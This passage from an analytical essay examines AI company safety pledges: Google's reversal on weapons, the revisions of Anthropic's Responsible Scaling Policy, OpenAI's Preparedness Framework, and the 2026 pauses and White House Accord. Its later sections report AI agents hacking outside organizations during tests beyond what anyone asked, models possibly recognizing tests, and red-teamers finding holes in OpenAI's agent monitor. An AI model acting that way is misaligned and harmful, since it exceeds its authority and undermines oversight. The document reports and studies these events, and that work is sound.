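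Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as the Jersey Evening Post reported in *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). These are meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). EPIC, an American privacy group, likewise objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the vague language leaves room for military weapons and surveillance.

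The critics seem right about the wording. Anyone could compare a proposed project with the old list, but under the new wording Google decides for itself what oversight is appropriate. The company's stated reason, that it wants democracies to lead, also explains only part of the change. It might justify building weapons for the United States, but it's harder to see why it required Google to drop its promise about surveillance that violates accepted norms.

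### Google's defence work since

By early 2026 Google was supplying AI to the Pentagon for unclassified work and negotiating over classified work. Expansión's *No a la IA militar* (2026) reports that Google proposed contract terms to prevent mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses". Google was one of several companies competing to replace Anthropic, which had insisted on similar limits. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in February and labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

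In late April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that the military could otherwise use Google's AI in harmful ways without their knowledge or the power to stop it, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). Google signed its AI contract with the Pentagon the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

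The contract allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It says that the AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that wording like "is not intended for" has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems in a similar deal.

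On 1 May the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned for the same reason in October.

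### Why one promise held

Both companies made their promises in public and risked only their reputations by breaking them. Each promise also pleased the company's own staff. But Google's became harder to keep. Maven was a small contract, but by 2026 Google was competing for a major role in military AI, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggested that a company insisting on limits might face more than lost sales. Merck's costs also rose, as the number of treatments grew about sixteenfold after 2001, but they remained small compared with its income.

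Competition made Google's promise harder to keep. If Google turned down a military contract, Amazon or Microsoft could take it, so Google lost the money and the Pentagon still got the AI. Even employees who disliked military work might have wondered what the promise achieved beyond keeping Google out of it. Merck's pledge didn't have this problem, because a donated ivermectin tablet helps the patient whatever other drug companies do.

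The people who wanted Google to keep its promise also had less power to punish it than in 2018. Far fewer employees signed the 2026 letter than had protested against Maven. One reason may be that Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Staff can't easily expose misuse in classified work either, because they don't know what the military does with the software.

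More principled leadership at Merck probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two companies. One chief executive, Roy Vagelos, chose to make Merck's promise, but four more have kept it since he left. A change of chief executive can't explain Google's reversal, because Pichai was in charge both when the company published its list and when it removed it.

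## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Google's promise kept it out of certain kinds of work. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that in some circumstances it would stop its main work, which is training and releasing more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, says that no company had published such a framework before and that eleven others have since adopted similar ones.

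### How the policy worked

Anthropic named several capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and tied each one to a set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones.

If tests showed that a new model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards, including filters to block dangerous questions and answers. It would also need stronger protection for the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would hold the model back, and if necessary stop training, until they were. Anthropic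 called the policy a "public commitment". It promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

The promise required little sacrifice in 2023, when language models could hardly do more than chat. Anthropic had also promised to meet standards for ASL-4 and above that it had largely yet to define.

Anthropic had two ways out of the pledge. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Williams and Freund quote the second, an escape clause in a footnote. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

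In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause now covered any company about as advanced as Anthropic and somewhat less careful, not only bad actors. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

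### Changes before 2026

The same revision, version 2.0, loosened some of the triggers. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and now required only further tests and faster preparation. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead had its staff make a reasoned case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. This is probably better science, since fixed tests go out of date, but it's harder for outsiders to check.

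On its page of current and past versions of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits to four lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and ran tests in one area that weren't designed to show the required safety margin. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking. The new policy doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

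In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to get past the filters than to obtain stolen weights.

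Later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company wasn't certain that the model had passed the threshold for weapons, but acted as a precaution. This decision is the best evidence that the policy worked. According to Anthropic (2026), the need to comply pushed it to develop more accurate filters, at a reasonable cost to the business. But the company had relaxed part of the standard days before the safeguards had to meet it. It gave a plausible reason, but didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

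The next threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaces the general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to advance the recommendations in the second list, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

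| Threshold | What Anthropic plans alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security that can resist state hackers |
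| Access and ability that would let AI systems carry out disastrous sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that they won't do so |
| Automating the research of large expert teams, or greatly speeding it up | Research new forms of security, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

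Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows, but doesn't guarantee it. In the fourth row it only expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in use, as Williams and Freund stress. The changes affect what it will do about more capable models. Under the old policy, the next level of security would have had to protect model weights from theft by states, a standard that the American research institute RAND calls Security Level 4. That standard is now a recommendation. Anthropic also removed the threshold for models that could do a junior researcher's work, and kept only the higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

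Anthropic removed the lower research threshold when its models were so close to crossing it that the company could barely rule out that they had done so. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would not have had to pause immediately, but it would have had to publish a case explaining the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own and how the company had dealt with that risk. Anthropic was already publishing a similar report voluntarily.

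Anthropic also removed references to cyber operations, a capability it had been assessing but had never made a formal threshold. Six months later, OpenAI gave cyberattacks as its main reason for slowing the development of its own models.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes the threshold for automated research.

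In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

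Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. It says it won't necessarily delay anything to do this.

The table compares these promises with the policy that they replaced, assuming each time that Anthropic's safeguards fall short.

| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
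| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| Rivals are close, but nobody outside knows how good their safeguards are | Pause | No promise to delay |
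| The model passes a weapons threshold but isn't highly capable | Pause | No stated promise to delay |

The fourth row is probably the most important, because AI companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed a reason not to pause, but now it has to delay only if there is strong evidence. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

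The first promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic pauses with a six-month lead while its rivals keep working, they will catch up in about six months and the promise will no longer apply. That could be long enough to finish a set of safeguards, but not to solve a research problem that takes years.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause in any other circumstances. The appendix to version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise applies. This wording gives some indication of the company's intentions, but any company is free to pause.

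Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated research. Suppose AI progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, but AI tools made up the difference and the pace stayed the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. It may be right, but both promises to delay depend on the threshold, so they now start later.

### Three reasons, tested

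Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, and behind them an argument about competition.

The thresholds were ambiguous. Claude passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

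Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a real problem, but it didn't stop the policy from working in May 2025, when Anthropic added the safeguards despite being unsure. Anthropic's narrower complaint is that it had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it can't persuade them with evidence it finds inconclusive itself. That explains why the policy failed to start wider action better than it explains why Anthropic should stop restraining itself. The new policy has the same problem. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

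Williams and Freund add a stronger version of this reason. If a company could be forced to pause once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a motive not to say so. A strict promise might therefore have led Anthropic to assess its own models' risks less honestly.

**The political climate was hostile to regulation.** Anthropic says governments have moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety has made little headway at the federal level in the United States. But in the same announcement it counts new laws in California, New York and the European Union among the policy's successes. These laws mostly require companies to write and publish safety frameworks. They don't make rivals pause, so Anthropic can welcome them and still find them too weak without contradicting itself.

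However, the climate had been difficult for some time, and the old policy already had an escape clause in case rivals were careless. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the clause when it needed to. Williams and Freund think this would have been worse, because the company would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has.

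**No company could meet the higher standards alone.** Anthropic's example is RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the world's most capable hackers from breaching a target they have made their top priority. RAND thinks reaching that level is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

The example proves less than it seems to. The security standard that Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations is Level 4, one step below the level that the RAND quotation is about. Anthropic could also pause even if a safeguard were impossible to build, and its old promise was meant for exactly the case in which it couldn't build the safeguards in time. But it couldn't pause and also keep up with its competitors.

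The third reason depends on the argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Whether the argument holds depends on how much danger the world avoids from Anthropic's next model when the company stops, and how much it loses in safety research and in the example the company would have set. Nobody can measure either well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which is some evidence that its example matters. On the other side, Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts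 that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A pause might set an example too. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have moved others to act.

Anthropic is judging these questions itself, and it would lose a great deal of money by pausing. Its argument could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want an independent estimate.

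Anthropic could still have kept its promise, but it became unwilling to because it had more to lose by stopping as the models improved. This is similar to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which a government can easily promise not to build flood defenses before anyone has built a house there. Anthropic did at least change the policy openly and before it reached the higher levels, which gave others some warning.

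### Was the promise ever binding?

Many of Anthropic's critics think it broke its word. In an online discussion of the rewrite, one of them wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had relied on the promise when deciding where to work. If so, some of Anthropic's staff were among those who depended on it.

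thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a similar charge from October 2026. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed version 3.0 among the decisions that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic is, because it gave up the unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company something, such as very strict filters on biology and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's general record, but it doesn't show that the company kept this promise.

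Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied to the critics that he had always expected large changes. He said a completely new way of managing risk was unlikely to survive in its first form, and that his own earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses. He had also seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans based on those promises. Another Anthropic employee had once defended the policy by saying its text made clear when the company would pause. The employee now says this was true of the text at the time, and that whether the text might change was a separate question.

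The critics see this reply as a concession. They say that a company that can rewrite the conditions whenever it likes never committed to pausing under them.

Anthropic has the better case on the wording of the policy. Its board could amend the policy, and nobody had the power to refuse. The clause about rivals had been there in some form since 2023, so the pause was always conditional, as Williams and Freund point out.

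The critics have the better case about what Anthropic let people believe. A reader who saw a "public commitment" in the introduction and an exception in a footnote could reasonably have thought the commitment was firmer. Williams and Freund write that many people understood the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky himself says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. If the employees spoke as the critic reports, they described a stronger promise than Anthropic had published.

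Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. This makes sense for people who had discounted the promise, but anyone who had believed it lost more. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

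### The Pentagon dispute

Version 3.0 appeared in the same month that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models, but no evidence establishes that one caused the other.

The dispute was about what one customer may do with the models, while the Responsible Scaling Policy deals with when the company may train and release them. Anthropic did not mention the dispute when it announced the new policy. The rewrite was also under way before its release, since at least one goal in the accompanying roadmap dates from 19 February. If Anthropic had been weakening its safety policy to please the government, one might also have expected it to give way to the Pentagon, and it did not.

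None of this rules out an indirect influence. Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory climate as a reason for the rewrite, and the government threatening its business was part of that climate.

### The reports that replaced the pause

In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised to disclose more about itself through a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If Anthropic relies on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, it must discuss its rivals' safeguards, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

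Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Readers can dispute a particular step, which was hardly possible with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold.

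Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. No model required a review when the policy began, though the company was already running trials of the process. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers, which is useful because management no longer decides alone. In July it slightly loosened another rule, so that the complete report must now go only to a group of at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance.

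The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers to reward for doing so. Anthropic had been only moderately confident that it would succeed. But Anthropic itself set the goal, wrote the report assessing the result and declared the goal met.

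EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promises a policy framework on the speed of AI development in its updated roadmap. The framework would return to the subject of the old pause commitment, this time as a proposal for public policy. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delay a proactive step.

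Anthropic may have activated part of the policy in November, shortly before its shares began trading. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports this, but it is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, so the claim needs confirmation. The activation would matter most if it concerned the threshold for automated research, because the promises to delay begin at that threshold.

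### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The requirements depend on which of two levels a model's dangerous capabilities reach. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

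OpenAI said it would use the clause only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's clause of October 2024. It depends on a rival's release, which anyone can see, while Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also kept its requirements as the default and made adjusting them the exception. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead made delay the exception for its most capable models, promising it only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are careful.

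The two policies could weaken each other. If a third company released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own safeguards until they were only slightly better. Anthropic could then no longer claim strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk, so its promise to match them would not apply. Each company would have followed its policy, and all three would be less careful than before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

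OpenAI's framework is changing too. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

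According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also said it was pausing internal training or holding models back when it needed more time to meet its standards. These practices are stricter than OpenAI would have to keep if a rival were careless. If the rewritten framework retains the April 2025 clause, OpenAI could still relax its requirements after a competitor's release.

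## AI developers' pledges since July 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work, and six American companies signed a joint safety statement at the White House. AI companies had made joint promises before, so there is some record of how well they keep them.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing new models for dangerous abilities with outside help, protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft, and publishing reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by summer 2024. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them and were meant to last until regulation covered roughly the same issues.

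Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and graded all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But parties that depend on a promise can't safely rely on it if they, like the researchers, can't see whether the company is keeping it.

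At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China, each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. This was a joint commitment to pause, but each company set its own thresholds and could revise them. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the signatories, still dropped its own pledge to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

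### Pauses after the July break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the most serious of several similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists others. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. A Meta model reached the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

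Most of the pauses that year followed such incidents.

| When | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success), for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Cyberattack tests run by outside firms, and some riskier training environments, for several weeks |
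| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks, and the general release of new frontier models |

Both companies also added controls. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built a monitor that should alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool, cut most of the traffic from its computing clusters to the internet, and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Safety experts welcomed the changes, though some wanted more.

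OpenAI's pauses had some basis in its Preparedness Framework, because Astra might have reached the Critical level. But the framework did not specify how long a pause should last or who would confirm that the pause had happened.

Employees of frontier developers had also called in an open letter for the industry to control its pace. Their chief executives took up the idea in September.

### Amodei's offer

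On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The other was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

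Amodei thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't deceive people or act on their own much, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Current models show those faults, so he now expects that even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for research on the models themselves, but less convincing for computer security and regulation, which companies and governments could have used the time to improve in 2023.

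He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

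Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has stopped training a model, because it still owns the same buildings, uses much the same electricity, and can run other work on the same computers. Someone with an employee's access could find out. Rivals might then be willing to stop as well, since they would no longer have to take the company's word for it.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Companies can avoid the problem by acting separately, which partly explains why their promises have mostly been unilateral.

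Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost immediately that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and pledged to match the offer of embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the idea. President Trump was sceptical about slowing down, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Microsoft and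 Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking other systems;
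2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the other layers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and noted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

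Nothing enforces the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official whose team negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government's foreign investment committee (CFIUS) compares the Accord with those agreements. By law, they must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, so government lawyers write that a company "will" or "shall" do something. The Accord's wording is "we believe each company should", and it uses "will" only for the regular meetings. The former official adds that the Accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

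The signatories did make a promise, but one with few details that anyone could check. In a closing passage that The Western Journal quotes, they say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it limited access and still claim to have kept its word.

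The companies also commit to less under the Accord than Amodei had offered two weeks earlier. An auditor might visit once a year and read what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator would be there full-time. The Accord doesn't commit anyone to slow down, either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

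Supporters of the pledge can point to its breadth. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. Two weeks earlier, only Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to give outsiders access. A weak promise from six companies may be a better basis for a law than a strong promise from one, because Congress would be asking companies to do what they had already promised.

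### What evaluators have been able to see

Before any of these pledges, METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot exercise. From February 2026, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw *chains of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, which companies usually hide from the public. METR used them to assess the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

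METR's list of updates shows that after the September pledges it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on risks from automated research (5 November). At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

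The OpenAI exercise is good evidence that outside access is useful, because two outsiders found weaknesses within three weeks in the monitoring system OpenAI relies on to decide when to pause. But a three-week test is much less than continuing access and doesn't by itself fulfil Altman's pledge. Amodei's essay of 30 November says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which is closer to what he promised. The value of this arrangement will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, since outsiders would not be reassured by an evaluator who found a broken promise but couldn't disclose it.

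### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. According to Scripps News, investors valued it at $2 trillion during the first day and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced three restrictions.

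Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of text. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

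It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial model launches "costly delays".

The third restriction is a trial. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

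Anthropic is using the six weeks to move staff and rebuild its systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already left model-building teams to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 others, some of them senior, are following. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it now also checks whether the method would make models harder to monitor.

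The pause is partial. UA.News, citing the notes to Amodei's essay, reports that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to its most capable ones, Mythos and Fable. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

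#### How much the steps restrain

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led OpenAI by three months, it would give up nearly half of that lead. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is only an eighth to a quarter of it. By that estimate, it is hard to argue that a six-week delay would give China the lead, even if all the American companies adopted it.

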